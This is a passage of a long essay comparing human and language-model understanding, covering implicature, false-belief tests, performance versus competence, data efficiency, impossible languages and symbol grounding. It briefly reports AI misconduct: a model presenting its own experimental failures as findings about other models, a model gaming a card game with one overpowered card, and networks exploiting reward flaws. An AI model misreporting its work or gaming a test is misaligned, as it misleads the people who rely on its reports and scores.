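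The mistakes are still informative. In one item, an older child asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music sheepishly asks the child to turn the volume down. People took this as a request, but a model took it as an apology for not considering the child's love of music.

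These errors are the opposite of the strictly logical readings of "if". They resemble the earlier errors in which models applied absent requirements in the car wash pairs and Llama 3.3 read "only if" into the pizza sentence. Judging how far to go beyond the words in a particular case still seems difficult for models. Training that rewards a model for finding hidden meanings would not necessarily fix this, and might make it worse. Training on pairs of cases that need different readings might help, but these studies did not test it.

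### Irony and mistaken beliefs

By 2024, GPT-4 was outscoring people on tests of irony and other non-literal language, according to the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Those tests had already been published, so its training data may have included them. There seem to be no comparable results on irony for the models of late 2026. Models may also have memorized false-belief tasks. In one well-known task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes the label. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original task but failed many simple variations of this kind.

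Researchers therefore began to write new tasks. In a 2024 study, Michal Kosinski tested GPT-4 on 40 new false-belief tasks, and it solved about as many as six-year-old children do. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-4 did less well on ToMBench, a broader collection, where it scored about ten points below people.

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models a harder task than answering questions about the Sally and Anne story. A model had to create such a situation itself by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. To give a character a false belief about where an object is, for example, it could let the character see the object, send them out and then move it. Some tasks required a belief about another character's belief, or several beliefs at once.

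GPT-5 succeeded on 80% of the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 48%. Two older and smaller Claude models succeeded on at most one task. The 40 human participants scored between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, not significantly differently from Sonnet. The participants used a drag-and-drop display, while the models worked in text. All the participants had also passed two simpler tasks beforehand, which should have raised their average. A computer program generated the goals, so GPT-5 could not have succeeded just by remembering published answers.

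Slater and colleagues found that GPT-5's success varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a hospital. They suggest that GPT-5 may not have a single general ability. On the false-belief tasks, the standard deviation of success rates across the five settings was about 4 percentage points for GPT-5 and 2 for people. With only 88 tasks in each setting, chance could produce a spread as large as GPT-5's, so this is weak evidence of a difference.

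The gap has closed on planning of this kind. GPT-5 has had a vast amount of language and no ordinary social life, roughly the reverse of the Nicaraguan homesigners. Unlike them, it did well on tests of false belief. The tests were different, but the contrast fits the view that experience of language is especially important for reasoning about false beliefs.

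## What follows when people and machines fail alike

People and language models make many of the same mistakes with unstated meaning. In Rapidata's survey, 28.5% of people chose to walk to the car wash, and people often missed the implied meaning of sentences like the one about pizza. Defenders of machine understanding can use such results against the claim that a model's mistake proves it does not understand. If people who know what a car wash is can get the question wrong, a model's wrong answer may not show much about its understanding either.

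### The argument in steps

The argument can be set out as follows.

1. A model gives a wrong answer to a question that depends on something unsaid.
2. Many people give the same wrong answer.
3. Those people nevertheless understand what the question is about.
4. If a wrong answer is compatible with understanding in people, it is compatible with understanding in a machine.
5. So the model's wrong answer does not prove that it lacks understanding.

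The second premise is true of the car wash question, but much less so of the sentence about mowing the lawn. People usually gave the expected answer to sentences of that type and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely did, so the model's usual answer was uncommon among people.

The third premise is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from outside the test. The people who chose "walk" presumably drive when they actually go to a car wash. A defender of the model also needs separate evidence, such as correct answers to new pairs of questions, one with the requirement and one without it.

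The fourth premise is true but doesn't establish much, because the same failure can have different causes. One student may leave a question blank out of panic, and another because they haven't read the book. The argument therefore shows that a failure alone does not prove a difference in kind, but not that the model failed for the same reason as people or that it understands.

When people fail a question too, a machine's failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't understand, but it is still evidence. Suppose that someone who understands the car wash question gets it wrong 28.5% of the time, and that someone who doesn't understand it always gets it wrong. One wrong answer then multiplies the odds that whoever gave it doesn't understand by 1/0.285, or about 3.5. If those who don't understand guess, and so are wrong only half the time, the factor is 0.5/0.285, or about 1.8. Asking the same model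 again adds less evidence than it seems to, because whatever misled it once will probably mislead it again.

### Knowing something and showing it

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish performance from competence when studying machines, as psychologists already do with babies and animals. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. An English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

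Babies drop their toys as if they did not expect them to fall, but this may only reflect poor control of their hands. They stare longer at an unsupported object that floats than at one resting on a surface, which suggests they know something about gravity. Chimpanzees might also fail to speak only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to it, so researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn a language.

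Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people machine limitations, or adapting the task to each. In one experiment, people looked at meaningless patterns that image-recognition networks had labelled as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The networks could only choose from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the networks more often than by chance.

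Many networks classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. After researchers trained networks on images in which texture was no guide to the object, the networks called such pictures cats, so different experience had removed this difference from people. But in a 2018 study, all nine networks tested did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone takes this as a deep difference because the task seemed fair to both people and networks. The result is good evidence of a limit on that type of network, but not on later language models.

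### The keys that the man holds

A dispute about grammar shows how much testing conditions can matter. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the outer noun "keys" goes with "are", and the inner noun "man" goes with "holds". A reader must track both pairs at once. Many linguists think the ability to put one structure inside another is central to human language.

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested whether four versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave the right form of a verb a higher probability than the wrong one in sentences with one clause nested inside another. The models rarely got the inner clause's verb wrong when its noun came just before it. When a phrase such as "near the cabinet" separated the two, the models fell below chance in one condition,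 where the inner noun was singular and the nouns on either side of it were plural. The researchers concluded that such models process nested structure poorly.

People had done better than chance on similar sentences, but under different conditions. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), an earlier study by Lakretz and other colleagues, 61 psychology students in Milan read 540 Italian sentences over two sessions and reported any errors they noticed. The students received instructions and began each session with 40 practice sentences. After every answer, the screen showed "Bravo!" or "Peccato…" ("Too bad"). GPT-2 received no instructions, practice or feedback.

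Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that Andrew Lampinen tried to compare models and people on more equal terms by giving another language model, Chinchilla, several example sentences before each test. Chinchilla then did better than the people, even in the hardest conditions. Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that people performed near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure, even after training.

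Chinchilla is a larger model than GPT-2, so the examples were not the only change. But GPT-3, which is larger still, also failed to beat chance in the hard condition without examples, so size alone probably does not explain the improvement. The few examples probably showed Chinchilla what kind of sentence was coming, much as practice had done for the students, rather than teaching it English grammar. The result removes one piece of evidence for a difference in kind, but people and models may still keep track of the nouns in different ways.

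### An inflated human standard

People can look better than machines when the two are tested under unequal conditions, or when we overestimate how well people perform. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses the term "anthropofabulation" for a bias that combines this overestimate with a human-centred definition of the ability. In animal research, this bias has led sceptics to compare children sitting on a carer's lap with chimpanzees tested by strangers from behind a screen.

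Buckner applies the charge to common criticisms of neural networks. Networks are criticized for exploiting flaws in the rewards they receive instead of learning the intended task, but people do this too. Players of the video game Fallout 4 have spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues for a few points each, and nobody concludes that they are incapable of real learning. Networks are also criticized for being unable to explain their decisions. In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers secretly swapped the option a person had chosen for another, and most people readily gave reasons for a choice they had not made. So even if Rapidata had asked people why they chose to walk, their answers might not have revealed the cause.

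Buckner wrote about image recognition and games, and deliberately left language aside. The charge also partly applies to the language tests, because the car wash pairs and the test about the homework question included only items on which most people agreed, which raised the human scores. But the researchers measured real people, so a critic can't attribute the whole gap to an idealized view of human ability. The opposite bias is also possible, since excusing a careful model by comparing it with people hurriedly tapping a button sets the human standard too low.

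*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) describes two ways of evaluating models unfairly. It defines competence as the capacity to meet a standard under fair conditions, without assuming that a machine has knowledge in the human sense.

Millière and Rathkopf call one bias "auxiliary oversight", which means overlooking the possibility that a model failed a test for some reason other than lacking the ability being tested. For example, researchers can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English. Comparing the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences often gets better results, because answering a question about grammar is an extra task. Too little computation can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf gave a model a sentence about making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, in which someone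 needed larger jars because something was too big. After only a few steps of internal processing, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more steps it favoured "glow sticks".

The other bias is "mechanistic chauvinism", which means treating any difference from the human method as proof that a machine lacks an ability. A machine that adds numbers by an unfamiliar method can still add, provided the method works in general. To find out whether it does, researchers may have to study the machine's inner workings as well as its answers.

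Critics can reasonably worry that auxiliary factors will become an excuse for every failure. In 2024 Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that models did worse on letter puzzles when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the puzzles required counting, which the models did badly. Researchers need to decide before the test whether counting is part of the ability or an obstacle to showing it, because otherwise either side can choose the answer that suits it.

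This matters especially for tacit meaning. Lampinen's examples prepared the model for the task without giving the answer, but the car wash question tests whether a model notices an unstated requirement. Jo's follow-up question about how the car would get washed hinted at that requirement, so the model's corrected answers don't show that it would have thought of the car without help.

### Comparing how they fail

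A critic who accepts all this can still argue that people and machines fail differently, even if they fail equally often. The table shows four comparisons that could help settle this. None would be conclusive, because further training might remove a difference, and similar behaviour might come from different mechanisms.

| Comparison | Would favour the experience claim | Would favour the kind claim |
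|---|---|---|
| Which questions they get wrong | Machines and people with similar backgrounds miss the same ones | They go on missing different ones |
| What brings on the errors | Missing experience, in both | Wording that misleads informed machines but not informed people |
| What a correction does | It carries over to new cases, as in people | It repairs only close copies of the original case |
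| Whether they notice a gap and ask | Machines learn to ask when something is missing | Machines go on guessing, or ask whether or not anything is missing |

To compare which questions they get wrong, researchers have to allow for chance. Suppose that a person and a model each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on about 49 questions and both wrong on about 9, so they will match on 58. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

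κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 0 if the two match on 58 questions and about 0.76 if they match on 90, although both score 70% in either case. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a blog post on work by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, reports a similar argument about success. Networks that recognise objects as well as people do may not recognise them in the same way, so researchers need tests that would expose any difference.

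In the Italian study of nested sentences, people and an older type of network both had more trouble with the inner verb than with the outer one when the two nouns differed in number. Lengthening the inner part made the problem much worse for the network but not significantly worse for people. So the match was only partial, although the students' practice may have contributed to the difference.

The causes of errors also overlap. The readers who took a wrestler for a prisoner were misled partly by what they knew. The models that recommended walking had the relevant knowledge but were apparently distracted by the distance. Wording affects people too, as when unschooled adults in Brazil reasoned better about problems set on a distant planet. A better experiment would vary both background and wording, for people and for models. If a distracting number hurt the performance of well-informed models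 much more than that of well-informed people, missing facts could not explain the gap. Lack of practice with distracting numbers still could, and testing that would require training the models further.

There is less evidence about corrections. After the model gave its corrected answers, Jo did not ask it about having tyres fitted or buying a gift card at the car wash. A person who had just realised that they must take the car with them to have it washed would probably drive to the tyre shop but still walk to buy the gift card. No published study seems to have tested whether models do the same after one correction.

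### Noticing what is missing and asking

Someone who realises that a request is incomplete can ask about it. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) uses "grounding" to mean the work speakers do to check that they understand each other, which is not its sense in this debate. In the conversations it analysed between people and models, people were three times as likely as the models to clarify something and sixteen times as likely to make a follow-up request. But the people were the ones making requests, so they had more reason to do both. A fairer comparison would put people and models in the same role.

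*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) uses 100 conversations between people playing the building game Minecraft. In each, an architect who could see a target structure told a builder how to make it. The researchers gave models the conversation up to a chosen point and compared their replies with what the human builder had done. When an architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", one model asked whether this meant a mirror image. The human builder had started building without asking and later had to make extensive changes.

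People hardly ever asked what an ambiguous phrase referred to, but they often asked about the task, such as whether they were going to repeat a pattern. The models asked more about ambiguous phrases and less about the task. People also often built something and then asked, "Like that?", which none of the models did. These differences don't always favour people, and they may partly reflect the test, because a builder can try something and wait for a reaction, while the models only had to produce the next reply. Models asked more questions, and more relevant ones, when they reasoned first.

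More recent systems still often fail to ask. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. The study began with the logs of three junior researchers who had used such an agent. In 176 of 203 cases where the researchers had reworded a question after seeing an answer, the final version contained information missing from the first. The missing information was most often the scope, such as the period or place.

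Wen and colleagues then removed details of this kind from complete questions, or made them vaguer, for instance by replacing "NSAIDs" with "pain relievers". Three agents, including one based on GPT-5.4, wrote reports that met the original need significantly less well. For the two agents whose citations could be checked, the cited sources supported the claims about as often as before, so a user might not notice a problem. The agents struggled to recognise that information was missing, and even when they did, they often carried on without asking. No human research assistants did the same tasks, so it's unclear how many would have asked.

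However, agents can sometimes identify what they need. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that if agents received the information they requested, they would complete about 15 percentage points more of the work when the goal was unclear, and about 8 points more when the context was unclear. The information would do less to stop them from breaking the user's constraints.

Training can also improve the questions a model asks. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask software users about details that matter to the task and that the users can supply. It performed as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. This somewhat supports the experience claim, but the requests were incomplete and the model always had a chance to ask before starting, so a model that asks about everything would also do well on this test.

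Measuring selectivity would help here too. Researchers could subtract how often a model asks questions when the request is complete from how often it asks when something is missing. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) allows this comparison. It tests five models on the same tasks under three conditions: complete instructions with a chance to ask questions, damaged instructions with that chance, and damaged instructions without it. The first condition shows how often models ask needlessly. To learn the missing requirement, a model has to ask about the right thing, because questions about how to carry out the task do not reveal it.

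Even a good question from a model is limited evidence of understanding, because the model still has to use the answer. *Is That Clear?* (2026) warns that answering a model's questions may make people feel understood and so less inclined to look for mistakes in what it does next.

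## How much experience people and machines need to learn

Comparing the mistakes of people and machines doesn't show how much experience each needed to learn. A child starting school can follow most ordinary conversation after hearing perhaps tens of millions of words, whereas developers train language models on trillions. Some people conclude that differences in understanding can't come from experience alone, because the child would then understand far less than the model.

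### A child's words and a model's

The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, estimated that children hear two to seven million words a year, which makes 10 to 35 million by age five. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) uses 50 million words to approximate what a child hears in early development. The table compares the 50 million figure with the training text of three models, assuming six bytes to a word and three quarters of a word to a token, which is roughly right for English.

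| Model | Training text | Approximate words | Multiple of 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 40 gigabytes | 6.7 billion | 130 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4 trillion tokens | 3 trillion | 60,000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36 trillion tokens | 27 trillion | 540,000 |

The psychologist Michael Frank estimated in 2023 that language models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children do. Qwen3 is well beyond that range. A person who heard seven million words a year would need almost four million years to hear its training text.

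These ratios exaggerate the problem, because Qwen3 also learned many things a five-year-old doesn't know, including computer code, dozens of languages and a great deal of chemistry. A more useful comparison is between a child and a model that has had only as much language as the child. If the model does worse, something other than the amount of language must explain the difference. That would not refute the experience claim, because the child may have had a different sort of experience.

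### What else could explain the gap

Evolution may have given children a head start in learning language. Chomsky argued that the sentences a child hears fit infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the right one. He concluded that they must be born with constraints on which grammars they consider. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and they call the constraints universal grammar.

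But people cannot have inherited much detailed knowledge through evolution. The human genome has about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits each, which is far too little to specify every connection in a brain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that genes must instead supply rules for wiring the brain that make some things quick to learn. This counts against the claim that human and machine understanding differ only in experience if "experience" means only what the child has been through, because part of the difference then lies in the learner. If the word also covers what the child's ancestors went through, the child has had far more than 50 million words' worth of experience.

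A second explanation is that children also see, act and converse. A parent who says "ball" is often holding one, and a child who misunderstands gets a reaction. This explanation fits the view that human and machine understanding differ only in experience, since the gap would come from the kind of experience rather than from the learner.

Models may also need so much text partly because nobody has made them learn from less. Text is cheap, and companies care more about making the most capable model than about using the fewest words to train it. The amount of training text in the table grew about four-thousandfold between GPT-2 XL and Qwen3, but this does not show that a model needs the extra text to learn what a child knows.

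### Models on a child's ration

BabyLM tests how much a language model can learn from less text. Since 2023, entrants have trained models on fewer than 100 million words or, in a harder track, fewer than 10 million. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese, because earlier rounds had supplied only English text. The most common test of grammar checks whether a model gives a sentence such as "The keys on the table are mine" a higher probability than "The keys on the table is mine".

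*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed the best entries from the first three rounds, along with similar studies. Models trained on child-sized text generally did not reach human level, despite having some advantages over children. Entrants may train a model on the same text repeatedly, so a model that reads 100 million words ten times processes a billion. Early organisers defended this by arguing that people can go back over what they remember hearing. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence that children learn grammar this way. The rules also limit the amount of text but not the amount of computation, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out.

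Bazin and colleagues found that training models on the simple language adults use with children had mixed effects, although models should benefit from it if it is the reason children learn quickly. Speech addressed to children made up only about 10% of the text used by the winner of the second round, and the winner of the 10-million-word track in the third round used none. Ordering the text from simple to complex did not consistently help either.

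Changes to how the models learned were more successful. One winning design, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks. Later winners built on it by blanking out easily guessed words less often, so training concentrated on harder ones. This is evidence that what a model learns from a fixed amount of text depends on how developers build and train it. It also suggests that part of the gap exists because developers haven't tried hard enough to make models learn from less text, though nobody knows how much of the gap better designs could close.

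Attempts to add other parts of children's experience, such as sight and conversation, are at an early stage. In the 2024 round, none of the entries that combined text with pictures beat the organisers' own model. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) concludes that neither training on dialogue nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development was enough. These experiments hardly rule out the explanation that children learn from conversing, because a child takes part in a conversation and usually wants something from it, while a model trained on transcripts processes what other people said to each other.

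### What one baby saw and heard

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that a baby wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of his waking hours in that period. The network learned to associate what was in view with what people were saying at the time. When the researchers gave it a word, such as "ball", and four pictures from the same recordings, it chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

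The result might have depended on something unusual about one family, so in 2025 Vong and Lake used automatic transcripts of more than 500 hours of recordings from three children. The networks trained on each child's recordings again learned to match words to things.

This is good evidence that a learner with no built-in knowledge of language can pick up the names of some visible things from a small part of a child's experience. It counts against the argument that the gap in data between children and machines must reflect an innate ability to learn words. But the main test covered only 22 words, while a two-year-old may use hundreds, including "more" and "gone", which do not name anything in view. The network also could not point at something and wait to hear its name. And recognizing which picture shows a ball takes much less understanding than knowing why somebody mentioned it.

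### Languages that nobody speaks

Chomsky also argues that children learn language quickly partly because they never consider rules that ignore how words group into phrases. Grammatical rules in human languages depend on this grouping. English speakers turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question by moving the "is" that belongs to the main clause, not the first "is" in the sentence. No known language has a rule that places "not" according to whether the number of words in a sentence is even or odd. Linguists call a language with such rules impossible.

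In 2023, Chomsky and two colleagues wrote in *The New York Times* that language models "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". If so, people start with a bias that models lack, and the difference lies in the learner rather than in its experience.

Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this claim in 2024. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on BabyLM's English text and on altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled or reversed the words, and others placed a verb's ending several words after the verb. The researchers compared the models' perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss (the average of −log p). A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) summarise the result by saying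 that the models performed worse as the languages became more impossible.

However, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that the versions models found difficult were simply more complex or more random. This is a strong objection to the shuffled versions, because if every sentence has its own random word order, even a perfect learner cannot predict the next word well, so high perplexity is weak evidence about the learner. The linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the experiments did not compare impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases, which is the contrast Chomsky cares about. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) adds that the ranking of the languages was arbitrary, because Kallini and colleagues did not explain what makes one more impossible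 than another.

Reversed English avoids the problem of randomness. The probability of a whole sentence is the same whether one multiplies up the probabilities of its words from the front or from the back:

p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … = p(wₙ) · p(wₙ₋₁ | wₙ) · …

Reversing sentences doesn't make them more random, so a perfect predictor would do equally well in both directions. Wang and Ma trained GPT-2 models on ordinary and reversed sentences, and their final loss was up to 2.25 times as high on the reversed ones. This suggests that GPT-2 learns some languages more easily than others for reasons other than randomness. LSTMs, an older type of network, showed little difference, so the gap probably depends on the network's design.

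Wang and Ma also tested a rule that placed the negative word according to whether the number of words was odd or even. GPT-2 did clearly worse with this rule on a small set of simple sentences, but hardly any worse on BabyLM's more realistic text. The counting rule tests Chomsky's claim better than reversed English does, because reversed English still groups its words into phrases. But Wang and Ma trained only one model in each condition, so chance could account for some of the differences.

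Studies of languages other than English have mostly supported Chomsky's description of the models. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) applied Kallini and colleagues' method to more languages and alterations, and found that models learned the impossible versions as well as the real ones, and sometimes better. *Anything Goes?* (2025) is more favourable to the models, finding that GPT-2 could usually distinguish a real language from altered versions of it, but GPT-2's results did not separate real languages as a group from impossible ones.

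A small model like GPT-2 therefore seems to have at most a weak and patchy version of the bias that Chomsky attributes to children. The evidence about children is indirect, since nobody has raised a child to speak an impossible language. Human languages may lack counting rules because such rules are awkward to use in conversation, rather than because children can't learn them.

### Learning on the job

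Some knowledge is scarce for any learner because hardly anyone writes it down. A new employee finds out within weeks how long a memo should be and which mistakes the manager minds, mostly by watching other people and being corrected. A language model's weights usually stay fixed after its release, so yesterday's correction doesn't affect its work today unless a person or program includes it in the model's input.

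The research group Epoch AI tested how well models can do its own staff's work, which depends on standards of this sort. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, including designing graphics, drafting short research articles and planning studies. Six models each had a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

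Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. The models were better at clearly defined work such as coding than at picking up patterns from examples. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple one. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities.

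Epoch tested six newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

Epoch's standard is the one it expects its staff to meet, and the designer presumably knew the house style well. A new employee might also produce a cluttered chart on the first day, but would then hear what was wrong with it. The models got no such feedback, so their scores are evidence of how well they infer unstated standards from examples and background, but not of how fast they would learn from correction.

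### Practice and memory

Developers could in principle keep training a model on its daily work, but a network trained on new material tends to lose older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Researchers in continual learning try to prevent this. A common alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and let the model keep notes, which it reads before the next task.

Until recently, notes did not help models much with unfamiliar tasks. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) describes a test in which models played an obscure card-based game, Earthborne Rangers, 10 or 30 times in a row. They had the rulebook, a list of the cards, and instructions that encouraged them to write down what they learned. Only the last fifth of the games counted, so they could experiment first without lowering their score. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8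 and GPT-5.5 hardly improved. They tried few of the available deck types and kept making the tactical mistakes that use up a player's cards. When Epoch gave them an experienced player's advice, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives. A guide that Epoch wrote later, with more specific steps, helped more.

This changed within months. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, which gives AI agents long tasks with realistic feedback, estimates that the speed at which agents learn within a task has doubled about every three months.

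High scores on such tests do not always come from broad learning. An October update on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page records that GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly in more than half of its attempts at Earthborne Rangers by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch then banned. Finding the card was clever, but it doesn't show that the model had improved at the rest of the game.

Results also depend on what a model can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which players must work out the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own set-up, which preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests. A model that appears unable to learn from experience may therefore be able to learn but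 have lost its record of that experience.

People can also lose the ability to retain what they learn. After brain surgery in 1953, the American patient Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, but he could still hold conversations and solve crosswords. So although fixed weights seriously handicap a model in a job, they do not by themselves show that it fails to understand what it is doing now.

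### Whether a slower learner is a different kind of learner

How fast a machine learns depends on whether one counts its pretraining. A network starts pretraining with random weights and needs far more text than a child, who does not start from nothing. After pretraining, the best models can improve at an unfamiliar game over ten attempts almost as much as people do. Pretraining may therefore give a model some of what evolution and childhood give a person, though through a very different process.

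In Adler's terms, needing more examples is a difference of degree, and two learners differ in kind only if one can learn something the other never can. The data gap does not show this, because a model that needed a thousand times as much text as a child to learn where "not" goes in a sentence would still have learned it.

The gap is a problem for the strict version of the experience claim, which says that differences in exposure explain every difference between human and machine understanding. BabyLM's entrants got different results from the same amount of text by changing how their models learned, so results also depend on the learner. Someone could still hold the weaker claim that enough experience would remove every difference in ability, even if people and machines need different amounts of it.

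The claim that human and machine understanding differ only in experience is harder to apply where experience is scarce. An office may have only a few dozen memos that show what its manager likes. A model that needed a million could not learn the manager's preferences there, even though it could in principle learn them with enough examples. Until someone builds a model that learns from fewer examples, slow learning has the same practical effect as a fixed limit.

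## Whether meaning can be learned without sensing the world

Some philosophers and linguists think that a language model trained only on text could never learn what a word like "car" means, because it has never seen a car. Others reply that people talk sensibly about many things they have never perceived. People who have been blind from birth discuss colours, for example, and most people who discuss uranium have never seen any.

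### A room, a dictionary and an octopus

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a locked room and receiving slips of Chinese writing through a slot. He knows no Chinese, but a rulebook in English tells him which characters to send back. His replies convince people outside that a Chinese speaker is writing them, though he still understands none of the Chinese. A computer running a program also handles symbols by rule, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. Silver (2026), in *Beyond Popular Science*, describes this as a distinction between syntax, the arrangement of symbols, and semantics, their meaning.

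Searle had in mind programs that dealt with tacit meaning. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had given computers schemas of restaurant visits so the machines could answer questions about what a story left out. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he did not eat it. Searle's argument implies that a program could get every such inference right without understanding the story, so good scores on implicature tests or the car wash question would not have changed his mind.

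One objection, known as the robot reply, is that the computer only lacks contact with the world, which a robot body with a camera and arms could provide. Searle answered that anyone who raises this objection already accepts his main point, that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He also thought the body would make no difference. If he were in the room and the room were inside the robot's head, some of the slips would come from the camera and some of his replies would move the arms, but he would not know this and would still only be matching characters. Searle believed that understanding depends on causal powers of the brain that a program does not reproduce. He was therefore claiming a difference in kind, since no further experience would give a program those powers.

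The argument relies on the intuition that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Many critics say that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system might understand what he does not. He replied that he could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head, and still not know what the characters meant. Silver objects instead that nobody writes a language model's rules. The model forms them during training and can apply them to new cases, such as working out the chance of drawing a cyan sphere from one of two containers. That makes a model less like a fixed rulebook, though Searle could answer that it is still following rules, even if it learned them.

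The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed a narrower problem in 1990, which he called symbol grounding. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more characters. Harnad proposed connecting some words to the senses and defining the others in terms of them. A person who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". In 2016 Harnad and several colleagues calculated that about 1% of a dictionary's words were enough to define all the rest. On Harnad's view, a learner must therefore connect some words to the world directly, though it might need only a few.

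Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this worry to language models in 2020. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and replies to one islander in place of the other. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus could not know what "coconut" means, because it has never connected the word to a coconut. They also predicted that the islander would notice the deception when she needed help with something new, such as building a coconut catapult or fighting off a bear with sticks. They tried the bear question on GPT-2, and its replies were useless.

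Current models give sensible answers to such questions, so this prediction has not held up. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells the story with an octopus that the islanders might never detect. The remaining argument is that the octopus's messages mean something only to the islanders who read them. Harnad, Bender and Koller all object to learning from words alone, but they leave open whether a machine with senses could do better. Their arguments are therefore compatible with the experience claim if "experience" includes sensing and acting.

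### A proof from ambiguity

*Large Language Models Understanding* (Nissani, 2025) presents what it calls a semi-formal proof that text-trained models cannot understand anything they write.

1. A community has a set K of N concepts and a set W of N words. A mapping L pairs each concept with one word, and its inverse leads from each word back to its concept. For simplicity, there are no synonyms or ambiguous words.
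2. What people have already said affects which word comes next. The probability of word wᵢ in context cⱼ is Pᵢⱼ.
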